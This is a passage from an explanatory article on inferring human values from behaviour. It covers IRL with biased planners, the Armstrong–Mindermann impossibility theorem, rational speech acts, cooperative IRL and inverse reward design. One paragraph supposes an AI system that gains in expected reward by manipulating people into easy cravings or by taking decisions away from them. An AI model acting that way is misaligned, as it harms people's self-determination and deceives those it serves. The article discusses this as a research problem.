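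They tested the method on 52 people who played a street-crossing game and 47 who played a driving game. In episodes the model had not seen, its most probable action matched the person's 65% of the time in the crossing game and 72% in the driving game. Standard adversarial IRL, which assumes unlimited foresight, matched 55% and 63% of the time. Simple imitation, which learns a policy but no rewards, did better than both, at 69% and 79%.

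The improvement in prediction does not show that Kim and colleagues inferred the players' values more accurately. They compared their reward function with the one learned by standard adversarial IRL. The two correlated at about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 in the driving game, not much less than two runs of the same method correlated with each other. Changing the model of planning therefore clearly improved the predictions but changed the inferred values rather little. Agreement between the two methods can't show that either reward function is right, since the methods share most of their assumptions.

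The inferred depth of planning might at least measure something real about a person. In the crossing game, people who reported more anxiety varied their depth less, but the relationship weakened and lost statistical significance once Kim and colleagues controlled for how well people played. In the driving game, more impulsive people changed their depth more when another car was close, but that measure differed considerably between training runs, so it is an uncertain guide to any individual.

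### Choosing tasks that expose the planner

If the observer can decide what the person does, some tasks are more useful than others. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, look for the tasks that reveal most about how someone plans. They score a task ξ by its expected information gain,

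EIG(ξ) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | D, ξ)]

where θ stands for the features of the planner that the observer wants to learn, D is the behaviour that the task produces, and H measures uncertainty. The score is the amount by which the observer can expect the task to reduce their uncertainty about the planner, calculated before anyone has done it.

In their test task, a player sees a branching diagram with a hidden reward of −4, −2, 2 or 4 at each point after the start. The player can click on a point to reveal its reward, for a penalty of 1, and finally chooses a path through the diagram. The simulated players planned one, two or three steps ahead. With only two levels in the diagram, all three kinds of player behaved so similarly that the observer could identify the number of steps no better than chance, one in three. With six levels, the observer was right 72% of the time.

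Dubey and colleagues also tried to infer how many revealed rewards a player could remember. No single diagram was best for every purpose, because some gave more information in total while smaller ones gave more per click.

This work takes the rewards as given and recovers features of the planner, so it does not infer values by itself. It is still relevant to the first step of the known-rewards algorithm. If the tasks with known rewards are too easy, people with different biases will behave alike in them, and the network will be unable to learn those biases from their behaviour. An observer would then apply a planner that looks unbiased to harder tasks, where the biases matter.

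### Predicting people on a large scale

Shah and colleagues trained small networks on artificial walkers, but later researchers have had far larger networks and records of real people's choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe Centaur, which they made by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on 160 psychological experiments written out as text. The text includes more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and they trained the model to predict only those choices.

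Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not seen in training better than psychologists' specialised models did in all but one of the experiments. On average (a geometric mean over all choices), it assigned a probability of about 64% to the option the person chose, compared with about 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. It also did better than Llama on experiments outside its training data, including one on logical reasoning, a subject that Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out.

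But Centaur outputs only the probability of each choice. It has no separate reward function and is not designed to recover values. In the notation p(R) = π, it gives the policy π for many situations without dividing it into a planner p and a reward R. Such a model could correctly predict what the donut eater does each evening, whether or not eating the donuts was a mistake.

Such a model might still be useful for inferring values. Many of the experiments tell participants how many points or how much money each outcome is worth, so they resemble tasks with known rewards. A researcher could hold the model fixed, describe a new situation with various possible payoffs, and look for the payoffs under which a person's choices are most likely. This would repeat the second step of the known-rewards algorithm with a much more capable planner. It would depend on people pursuing points in an experiment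 the same way they pursue what matters to them elsewhere.

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on the same experiments and tested what their predictions depend on. Critics had suggested that such models mostly continue patterns in a person's earlier choices. In 27 experiments, Oh and Gobet replaced the text's details of what participants saw and the feedback they received with vague placeholders such as "a shape". On average, this pushed the models' predictions below chance, so the earlier choices alone cannot have been enough. Removing the instructions worsened the predictions much less.

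Oh and Gobet do not regard their models as explanations of behaviour, because the models don't describe how people arrive at a choice. They recommend using them to estimate a *noise ceiling*, the best prediction any theory could achieve given the randomness in people's choices. Researchers who write biases into the planner by hand could compare their own model with this ceiling. If it falls well short, people are doing something systematic that the model leaves out, but the researchers can't tell from the shortfall whether the missing part is a bias or a preference.

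The estimate is reliable only for the kinds of experiment in the training data. On new participants in familiar experiments, models with fewer than a billion parameters could match a reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. On unfamiliar experiments, the models differed far more, and the larger ones were clearly better. A planner for value inference would have to work mostly in unfamiliar situations, since few of the important choices in a person's life resemble a laboratory task.

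An ordinary chatbot would be a poor substitute. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested language models on a larger collection of experiments, with about 208,000 participants. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant made it worse at predicting people. The gap was wider in newer models, and was among the widest in reasoning tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that raw models may pick up human biases from text, and that later training towards correct answers overwrites them. If so, a chatbot would be less useful for recognising those biases in someone's behaviour.

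Researchers also cannot use these collections to test the assumption that Shah and colleagues relied on most, that a person plans similarly in similar tasks. Oh and Gobet point out that each participant appears in only one experiment, so nobody can check whether someone who discounts steeply in one experiment also does so in another. Binz and colleagues gave the models personal details such as a participant's age, nationality, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results, but these made almost no difference to how well the models predicted that person's choices.

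## The case that behaviour cannot separate biases from values

Suppose a successor to Centaur could predict every choice a person would ever make. Paul Christiano argued in his 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, published on the website Arbital, that nobody would know how to infer what the person wants from those predictions. He imagined a researcher with unlimited computing power and a table of what someone would do after any sequence of observations. The researcher only has to find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano called this the easy version of the problem because no information about behaviour is missing, and he thought it was wide open.

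Christiano's reason is that a perfectly accurate model of a person repeats that person's mistakes. Any improvement on the person's behaviour therefore has to come from a model of error, which he wrote "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". Accurate predictions no longer show that the inferred values are right, as Shah and colleagues later found when their network predicted behaviour well but inferred worthless rewards.

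Christiano accepted that simple error models work for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but not for designing a city or running a company. Human decisions come from a tangle of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. The most principled answer to what the brain optimises is therefore probably "reproductive success", which isn't what anyone hopes to learn. He thought that progress in cognitive science was more likely to show that the question was badly defined than to answer it.

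All this is one researcher's judgement that the problem is hard, and a good idea could overturn it. The theorem Armstrong and Mindermann published in 2018 is harder to get around.

### Three explanations for a slice of cake

Suppose a guest chooses cake at every party. She may want cake and choose well. She may dislike cake but choose so badly that she always gets what she likes least. Or she may want nothing and just follow the rule "choose cake". All three explanations predict the same behaviour at every future party, so watching her for longer won't show which is correct.

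Armstrong and Mindermann show that explanations of these three kinds exist for any policy, however complicated:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Follows the person's policy, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything |

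They call these pairs degenerate. None of them separates a person's mistakes from their values, because the person never makes a mistake in the top row, makes one at every step in the middle row, and has nothing to get wrong in the bottom row.

In general, any reward function R is compatible with everything the guest does, even one that rewards her only for falling into canals. The proof pairs R with a planner p that outputs her actual policy π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π. Since π already covers every situation she could be in, no further observation can rule R out.

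IRL researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Watching an optimal agent in enough different environments can resolve most of them, except for the scale of the rewards, but watching in more environments doesn't help when the planner is unknown.

Economists have encountered a case much like the table's top row. Rawat and Rust point out that a researcher can always set the reward for an action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. For the donut eater, a donut dinner is worth log 0.7 = −0.36 and a café dinner log 0.3 = −1.20. The softmax rule with β = 1 turns these rewards back into 70% and 30%, and the same method fits any record of behaviour.

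Fixing the planner in advance removes much of this freedom, but not all of it. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), an observer who knows that someone follows the softmax rule still can't detect rewards that cancel out along the way, however rich the data are. An example is a bonus for entering a street corner and an equal penalty for leaving it.

### What a wrong guess could cost

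The ambiguity would matter less if a machine could find a policy that did tolerably well under every candidate reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that no such policy exists. They measure *regret*, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

Here V(π, R) is the total reward, as R counts it, that the machine can expect from following π, and V*(R) is the most that any policy could achieve. In an early version of the paper, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2018), they prove the result by comparing R with its reverse, −R. Whatever a policy gains under R it loses under −R, so the two regrets add up to

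Reg(π, R) + Reg(π, −R) = V*(R) + V*(−R)

The right-hand side is the gap between the best and worst total rewards that R allows, which doesn't depend on the policy. The two regrets add up to this gap, so at least one of them must be at least half of it. If we choose the R with the widest gap, every policy therefore risks at least half of the largest possible regret.

Suppose an assistant has to book dinner on two evenings. The person either gains 1 from each café dinner and loses 1 from each donut dinner, or the other way round. If the assistant books the café twice, the regret is 0 in the first case and 4 in the second. If it books one of each, the regret is 2 in both cases. No plan can guarantee a regret of less than 2, which is half the maximum.

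This is a worst case, and it should worry us only if we have no reason to think one reward function more plausible than its reverse. Machine learning has many such "no free lunch" theorems, and researchers usually get around them by preferring simple explanations to complicated ones. More surprisingly, Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem here.

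### Why simplicity does not help

They measure the simplicity of an explanation by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A standard prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit in that program. Evidence can normally overturn a prior, but these explanations all make the same predictions, so no observation can change the odds between them.

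*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a commentary on the paper, makes this point with two physical theories whose predictions are identical. Either theory can be used to make predictions, so in practice it doesn't matter which is more likely to be true. It does matter for a machine that acts on someone's preferences, because two explanations that predict the same behaviour can call for opposite actions.

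The argument has two steps. The first is that no explanation of a person's policy can be much simpler than the degenerate pairs. Suppose the shortest program for the policy is a million bits long. Each degenerate pair in the table consists of the policy plus a short instruction, such as "give 1 for whatever this policy does, then pick the highest". If the instruction takes at most 100 bits, the pair takes at most 1,000,100. Any other pair that fits the policy, including the true one, produces the policy when its planner is applied to its reward function. If the instructions for doing this also take at most 100 bits, the pair must be at least 999,900 bits long, because otherwise the pair and the instructions would together form a program for the policy shorter than a million bits. The true pair can therefore be at most 200 bits shorter than the degenerate ones.

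The second step is that any *reasonable* pair, meaning one that matches human judgements about when people are rational, is considerably longer than a degenerate one. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture. They argue that a reasonable pair has to describe biases in great detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to specify the size of that effect for each person and each product. If such detail made the pair only 50 bits longer, the prior odds against it would be about a quadrillion to one.

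They also point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour without finding one.

This second step is the weakest part of the case. A reasonable pair contains more information than the policy, but it isn't necessarily longer than the shortest program for the policy. Fred may smoke because his brain weighs his plans for his health against a craving. If so, the shortest program for his behaviour might do the same, and it would already contain something like his real planner and rewards. A degenerate pair would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one, because it would need that program plus an extra instruction. The long failure to find a simple method is only modest evidence against this possibility, because nobody has had anyone's complete policy to work from.

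The reversed explanation is a problem even if the conjecture is false. If planner p and reward function R fit someone's behaviour, then so does the pair with both signs reversed. The reversed pair is also about as simple, because a program that searches for the lowest number in a list is about as long as one that searches for the highest, and changing the sign of every number doesn't make the list longer. So a search for the simplest explanation could find exactly the right structure in a person's mind without showing whether the person was pursuing or avoiding the things in it.

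### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" language, meaning one in which a few basic operations take only short programs. These operations are applying a planner to a reward function, reversing the signs of both, attaching a reward function of zero, attaching a planner that picks the highest number, and turning a policy into the planner or the reward function of a degenerate pair. Ordinary programming languages can do all of this in a few lines.

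The theorem is false in some languages. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large, and what makes a language reasonable is an unsolved problem. A language could use the single symbol 0 for the true planner and reward function and need millions of symbols for every other pair, but its designer would already have to know the true pair. A less extreme language, with short words for "craving" and "lapse", would also favour reasonable explanations, but only because its designers had built human judgements about rationality into its vocabulary.

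The same constants affect what the theorem implies. Armstrong and Mindermann treat two explanations as equally complex if their lengths differ by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a difference of only ten bits changes the prior odds by a factor of about a thousand. A simplicity prior could therefore strongly favour a person's real reward function over its reverse, or just as easily favour the reverse, even when the two explanations count as equally complex.

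Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. An appendix discusses a penalty for slow programs, but the planner that ignores rewards runs about as fast as the policy itself. Penalising only the reward function's complexity doesn't help, since the same planner works with a reward of zero, and penalising only the planner's complexity favours the one that picks the highest immediate reward. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three rows of the table, but not a mixture that uses one row in half of the situations and another in the rest.

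### How people manage it

People work out each other's goals every day, and the observers in Baker's maze experiments largely agreed with one another, which seems to conflict with the theorem that goals cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers too. Since people often reach the same conclusions, they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*. Nobody can deduce these assumptions about the planner or the reward function from behaviour, and a machine would need them before it could learn the rest from data.

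The restaurant model of Evans and colleagues shows how much such assumptions help. It allows only six kinds of planner, and none of them seeks out the worst meal. In the early version of their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann say it is unsurprising that the inference works with so few planners. They don't mean this as a criticism, since every method has to assume something.

If people already share the necessary assumptions, researchers might be able to write them down, which Armstrong set out to do in a 2019 research agenda. It is unclear how much people agree. Studies that the paper cites found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. People probably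 agree enough to judge a walk to a donut shop, but there may be no common standard for judging the design of a city, where Christiano thought simple error models would fail.

### Evidence from brains and from words

A policy describes what someone does, but not how their brain produces that behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who has been playing very confidently. She may want his money and expect to win because her cards are good. Or she may be attracted to Bob, judge from his confidence that his hand is better than hers, and hope to flatter him by letting him win.

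The paper gives a short program for each Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call in this hand, but anyone who reads the code can tell which Alice wants to win money.

Reading the code works because the programmer has accurately named a variable "chance of winning". Neurons have no such labels, so a neuroscientist would need some principle for deciding that one pattern of activity is a desire and another a habit. Evidence about the brain could still rule out many theories of what a person wants. If Fred's brain predicted the effects of smoking on his health and compared them with other outcomes, the theory that he wants nothing and follows a fixed rule would be much less plausible. The principle that neuroscientists need might also be far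 simpler than a full list of human biases.

Fred telling us that he wishes he didn't smoke doesn't settle whether he values smoking. A complete policy includes everything he would ever say, so his words are more behaviour to explain. A Fred who loves smoking, but whose planner always makes him say the opposite of what would serve him, would say the same thing. To use what he says as evidence of his values, we need a rule such as "if someone sincerely regrets a habit, count the habit as a mistake".

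That rule needs exceptions, although most people would accept it. A gambler may regret losing a bet that was sensible when they made it, and a person at dinner may express regret about a dessert because the company expects it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) lists similar reasons why someone might rank one option above another: a deep ethical commitment, a passing whim, conformity, a misunderstanding, or an attempt to influence what the AI system does later. People's reports about their own values can also depend on the order of the questions, and then we would need another rule to decide which answers to believe.

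### Assuming that people are competent

The idea that someone dislikes cake and always chooses it by mistake seems absurd because we assume that people are at least fairly good at getting what they want. Shah and colleagues relied on this assumption when they started their network as a nearly perfect planner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) formalises it by setting a limit ε on how far each demonstrator's behaviour can fall short of the best possible. The method then keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit.

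Suppose two friends with the same tastes each choose between a café and the donut store next door. The first friend's choices are never more than 1 unit of value worse than the best option. This friend goes to the café, so donuts can be worth at most 1 more than the café. The second friend's choices are never more than 4 units worse than the best option. This friend buys a donut, so the café can be worth at most 4 more than donuts. Together, the two choices imply that the value of the café minus the value of donuts is between −1 and 4.

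A tight enough limit excludes the reversed explanation. If the café is really worth 5 more and somebody with a limit of 4 chooses it, the reversed reward function would imply that the choice left them 5 worse off, which is more than the limit allows. But the method assumes that the declared limits don't exclude the true rewards, and it is hard to know how far someone's choices fall short of what they want without knowing what they want. If each cigarette leaves Fred 5 worse off and a researcher declares a limit of 2, the method will discard his real values.

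Assuming that people are competent also fails to exclude the other degenerate explanations, because a person who wants exactly what they do, or who wants nothing, never falls short. The more competent we assume Fred to be, the more likely it becomes that he smokes because he wants to. Researchers would therefore have to combine the assumption with another criterion, such as a preference for reward functions that are simple and stable over time, and decide how to weigh the two.

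A weaker assumption is that people eventually become competent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that if a learner's average loss shrinks towards zero, an observer can do nearly as well as the learner by assuming that the learner's latest action is the best one. But no algorithm is guaranteed to find how much better that action is than the alternatives. They also show that if the learner instead settles into the softmax rule with a known β, the observer can recover the sizes of the rewards from how often the learner takes each action, apart from a constant that the observer has to fix.

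### When the observer knows the bias

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows nothing about the planner, whereas *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) assumes that the observer knows the planner exactly, including how the person discounts the future and how noisy their choices are.

In their example, joining a gym is worth −1, exercising at the next step is worth −16, and the benefits at the step after that are worth 30. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0. A naive person joins and then goes home, while a sophisticated one foresees this and never joins. Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* person, who sticks to the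 original plan and exercises.

They prove that, with softmax noise added, the behaviour of naive and sophisticated people determines the rewards only up to changes that shift the values of all the actions in a state by the same amount. This ambiguity matters. Suppose a second person enjoys joining (worth 1) and enjoys exercising (worth 2), but aches badly afterwards (worth −6). If she is naive, joining is worth 1 to her at the start, since she plans to go home afterwards, and exercising is worth 2 − 6/2 = −1 once she is there. These values match the first person's, so the two behave identically.

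A machine correcting for their discounting would count present and future rewards equally. Exercise would then be worth −16 + 30 = 14 to the first person and 2 − 6 = −4 to the second. The machine should encourage the first to stay and the second to go home, but it cannot tell from their behaviour in this situation which is which. Skalse and Abate prove that ambiguities like this arise in nearly every task of limited length, unless the person gives the next step's reward the same relative weight as the machine does.

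They conclude that IRL alone may not be enough to find out what such people want. However, their theorems concern one environment at a time. This ambiguity is also easier to reduce than the one Armstrong and Mindermann found. If the after-effects of exercise came a step later, exercising would be worth −16 + 30/3 = −6 to the first person and 2 − 6/3 = 0 to the second, and they would start to behave differently. An observer could also assume that exercise tends to be unpleasant at the time and good for people later.

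### Facts and values

Armstrong and Mindermann see their theorem as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from facts about what is without a further assumption. The match is not exact, because what Fred wants is arguably a fact about him, much like what he believes. The early version of the paper states the point more carefully, saying that to infer an "ought" from an "is", we need an assumption about how the one influences the other. For Fred, this is an assumption about how desires lead to actions, and evidence from psychology may bear on it. Hume's argument applies fully to the later question of whether a machine should serve Fred's cravings, his considered wishes or his health.

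*The Specification Trap* takes the stricter view that more data about behaviour can never close the gap, because what people chose and what they ought to choose are logically distinct. It also considers the reply that researchers could assume a moral framework and use data only to fill in its details. It answers that treating human values as a utility function is already a moral commitment, and one that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's work shows to be mistaken. Armstrong and Mindermann already accept that someone has to make assumptions, so the disagreement with them here is about which ones to make.

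The choice of assumptions becomes urgent once a machine can change the people it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that sees people buy a product after manipulative advertising and concludes that they like it. The purchases could mean that people have acquired a new desire, or that the advertising has overridden the desires they still have.

A machine that isn't sure which explanation of a person's behaviour is right may still have a reason to manipulate them. Suppose it can get a reward of 10 by serving the person's ordinary wishes, or it can give them a craving that is very easy to satisfy. If there is a 10% chance that the craving counts as a real desire, worth 100, and a 90% chance that it doesn't, in which case the person's ordinary wishes still yield 5, then manipulation has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5. Even if the machine were certain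 of the person's real wishes, it could gain by taking decisions away from them if they pursue those wishes badly. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their formalism cannot yet represent self-determination, so it would not penalise the machine for taking it away.

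## The case for reading behaviour as communication

The methods described so far treat people as if they were acting alone. Ho and Griffiths point out that people change what they do in response to the system they are dealing with, and someone who knows that a machine is learning from them has a reason to make their wishes clear. Suppose an assistant is following the walker for the first time, and the café and the donut store face each other at the end of the same street. The walker might cross to the café's side early, taking a few extra steps, so that the assistant can tell where they are going. An observer who assumes that the walker only wants dinner has to attribute the extra steps to error or to a liking for that side of the street. Treating the steps as a signal to the assistant lets the observer infer the destination correctly and sooner.

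On this view, much behaviour that looks irrational makes sense if one of the person's aims is to be understood. The view can't explain Fred's daily cigarette, which is not a message to anyone, or the donut eater's seven dinners if nobody is watching. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because "people are trying to be understood" is itself an assumption about the planner, though it is one that people make about each other whenever they talk.

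### A game with three objects

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume speakers are cooperative and use that assumption to work out what they mean. Someone who hears "I ate some of the cookies" concludes that some are left, because a cooperative speaker who had eaten them all would have said so. In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) turned this idea into a model that makes numerical predictions. Researchers now call it the *rational speech acts* (RSA) model.

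Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, explain it with a game that uses a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of the objects in mind and can say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". The model has three layers:

1. A *literal listener* knows only what the words mean, and divides its belief equally among the objects that a word fits.
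2. A *speaker* picks a word by the softmax rule, and values each word by the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener would give to the right object.
3. A *pragmatic listener* applies Bayes' rule to the speaker.

In symbols, the second and third layers are

P(word | object) ∝ exp(β log P_literal(object | word))

P(object | word) ∝ P(word | object) × P(object)

The second formula is Bayesian inverse planning, with a choice of words in place of a choice of route.

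When β = 1, the speaker's probabilities are proportional to the literal listener's. The literal listener assigns the blue circle probability 1 after hearing "circle" and 1/2 after hearing "blue", so a speaker referring to the blue circle says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" are equally good, so the speaker uses each half the time. A pragmatic listener who initially considers every object equally likely and then hears "blue" assigns the blue square probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6.

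| Word | Literal listener | Pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|
| "blue" | blue square 50%, blue circle 50% | blue square 60%, blue circle 40% |
| "square" | blue square 50%, green square 50% | blue square 60%, green square 40% |
| "circle" | blue circle 100% | blue circle 100% |
| "green" | green square 100% | green square 100% |

The listener's confidence depends on how careful it assumes the speaker is. With β = 4, a speaker who means the blue circle says "blue" one time in 17, and the probability of the blue square after "blue" rises to 89%. Prior expectations can also outweigh the evidence from the speaker's choice of word. If the listener had thought beforehand that the speaker was twice as likely to mean the circle as the square, then with β = 1 the circle would remain the better guess, at 57%.

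Frank and Goodman tested the model by asking people to bet on the answers in games like this one. When 206 people bet on which word a speaker would use, their average bets correlated with the model's predictions at 0.98. Another 263 people bet on which object a speaker meant. Frank and Goodman estimated the prior from a third group, who knew only that the speaker had used an unfamiliar word. With that prior, the model's predictions correlated with the listeners' bets at 0.99. Part of this agreement is trivial, because ruling out the squares after hearing "circle" doesn't require a theory of communication. The correlation was still high, at 0.87, when predictions of 0% and 100% were excluded.

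These results are mostly about listeners, much as Baker's maze experiments were about observers. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, write that "rational" in the model's name describes what listeners assume about speakers, and that how rational speakers are is a separate question. There is plenty of evidence that speakers are egocentric and make mistakes. They also often say more than the model requires, perhaps because they aren't sure the listener will draw the inference. People also seem to differ in how many layers of reasoning they use. When a game needed one more layer of "she thinks that I think", most participants did no better than chance, although about 15% of those in one complex experiment showed some sign of it. A machine that learns what people want needs the model to describe speakers accurately as well as listeners.

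### Showing and doing

People can also communicate through the way they carry out a task. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, give the example of cooking a chicken. A cook who is alone washes their hands and gets on with it, but a cook who is teaching a beginner may wash them slowly and conspicuously, to show that raw meat must not touch the other food. Their model adds a layer to inverse planning, just as RSA adds one to literal meaning. An observer first works out P(R | path), the probability of each reward function R given a path, on the assumption that the demonstrator is only doing the task. A teacher then chooses paths according to

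P(path | R) ∝ P_observer(R | path)^α

where α measures how strongly the teacher favours the most informative paths.

In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid towards one of three goals. Some only had to reach it. Others had to show a partner where the reward was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner did. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often people approached from the side that best ruled out the other goals. People showing a partner chose that side in 1.82 of three attempts on average, compared with 1.05 for the others. They did this even though anyone who saw the end of the path would know the goal anyway.

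The second experiment, with 58 people, used a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, and participants knew which. Those doing the task walked efficiently to the goal. Those showing it took roundabout routes over several safe colours and sometimes walked back and forth across them. They returned to a square 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 times for those doing the task. These detours don't help with reaching the goal, but they show an observer which colours are safe. Someone who crosses an orange tile once may have accepted a penalty to save a few steps, while someone who crosses it repeatedly must think it is safe.

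Safe tiles carried no penalty, so the detours lost no points, and the two groups scored about the same. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many points people would give up to be understood. Ho and colleagues also gave both sets of paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that people are only doing the task. It recovered the true rewards better from the people who were showing, so an observer can benefit from teaching without knowing about it.

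### Robots that expect a teacher

A robot could go further and interpret people's behaviour by assuming that they are teaching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defined the game Russell had proposed, in which the person and the robot both receive the person's reward. Finding the best pair of strategies reduces to solving a POMDP, provided that both players are rational and can agree on their strategies beforehand.

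Real people do neither reliably. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced the perfectly rational person with one who follows the softmax rule:

P(a | s, b, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a; θ))

Here θ is what the person wants and b is the robot's current belief about it. (The full formula also includes the robot's own latest action.) Because Q depends on b, an action can be valuable for what the robot learns from it as well as for its effect in the kitchen. The robot updates its belief by applying Bayes' rule to this formula. This definition is circular because an action's value depends on how the robot will interpret it, which in turn depends on the action's value. Fisac and colleagues solve for the two together, working back from the end of the task.

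In one example, a person wants soup, which contains no spinach, but a robot initially thinks they want salad, which does. The person then waits. In standard inverse reinforcement learning, the robot assumes that the person acts as if the robot already knew the recipe. Someone making salad might then wait for the robot to add the spinach, so the pause doesn't correct the robot's mistake. If the robot instead expects the person to teach it, it infers that they probably want soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added spinach rather than waited.

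With four recipes and a robot that starts with no idea which one the person wants, the two approaches cooked the right meal this often:

| Simulated person | Standard IRL | Robot that expects a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The simulated people were programs that followed the model the robot assumed, so the right-hand column shows what is possible when the robot's assumption is exactly true. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solved larger cooking games of this kind, and teaching again emerged from the solution without being programmed in.

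Cooperation also requires a shared convention, and more than one may work. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who can press a red or a blue button and a robot that can fetch a red or a blue object. The blue button can stand for either object, as long as both players expect the same meaning. People usually settle on matching the colours, but the model does not explain why.

### A written reward as evidence

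A designer who writes a reward function for a robot is also trying to communicate, and designers sometimes forget things. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer doesn't think about lava, so the reward function gives it an arbitrary value, and the robot drives into the lava it later encounters.

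Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in the light of the environment that the designer had in mind. They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features, w·φ, where φ counts things such as steps and squares of grass. Suppose the designer considers writing the weights w̃. In the training environment, these would lead the robot to accumulate certain average feature totals, φ̃. If the designer's true weights are w, that behaviour is really worth w·φ̃. A designer who chooses between possible rewards by the softmax rule therefore writes w̃ with probability

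P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Suppose the training map offers ten steps along a dirt path or a shortcut of six steps over grass, and each step costs 1. The designer can write a reward that ignores grass, which sends the robot over it, or one that subtracts 2 for each square of grass, which sends the robot along the path. If the true penalty for grass is 2, the path is worth −10 and the shortcut −18, so with β = 0.5 the designer writes the penalty 98% of the time. A designer who doesn't mind grass writes it 12% of the time. Seeing the penalty is therefore good evidence that the designer wants to protect the grass. But a designer whose true penalty is 5 would write it nearly 100% of the time, so the robot can hardly tell a true penalty of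 2 from one of 5, because both lead to the same behaviour on this map.

The written reward provides no evidence about lava, so it leaves the robot's beliefs about lava unchanged. Because the training map has no lava, every φ̃ contains zero squares of it, and the weight on lava disappears from both the exponential and Z(w).

A robot that is uncertain about the weight on lava may still drive into it. Suppose the weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, and that crossing two squares of lava saves four steps. Compared with going round, crossing is worth −16, 4 or 24. The average is 4, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of possible weights and choose the route with the best worst-case reward across the sample. Here the worst case for crossing is −16, so the robot goes round.

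In their simulations, robots that made this inference and planned cautiously drove into lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The approach also worked when the robot had no category for lava and only 50 sensor readings for each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when the designer had written the reward in terms of a classifier's labels. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because it had to use behaviour planned from the labels to infer a reward defined as weights on the raw sensor readings.

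This kind of caution has a drawback, since the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava. The tests also used simulated designers, and the model assumes that designers make only random errors. The robot would therefore misread a designer who systematically underestimates some danger, as in the case of the donut eater. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also assumes that designers make only random errors, but it can use any set of possible true rewards over which a computer can do Bayesian inference.

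### Feedback as a choice from a set

Words, demonstrations and written rewards are all things that a person chose when they could have chosen something else. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a single formula for all of them:

P(c | r) ∝ exp(β r(ψ(c)))

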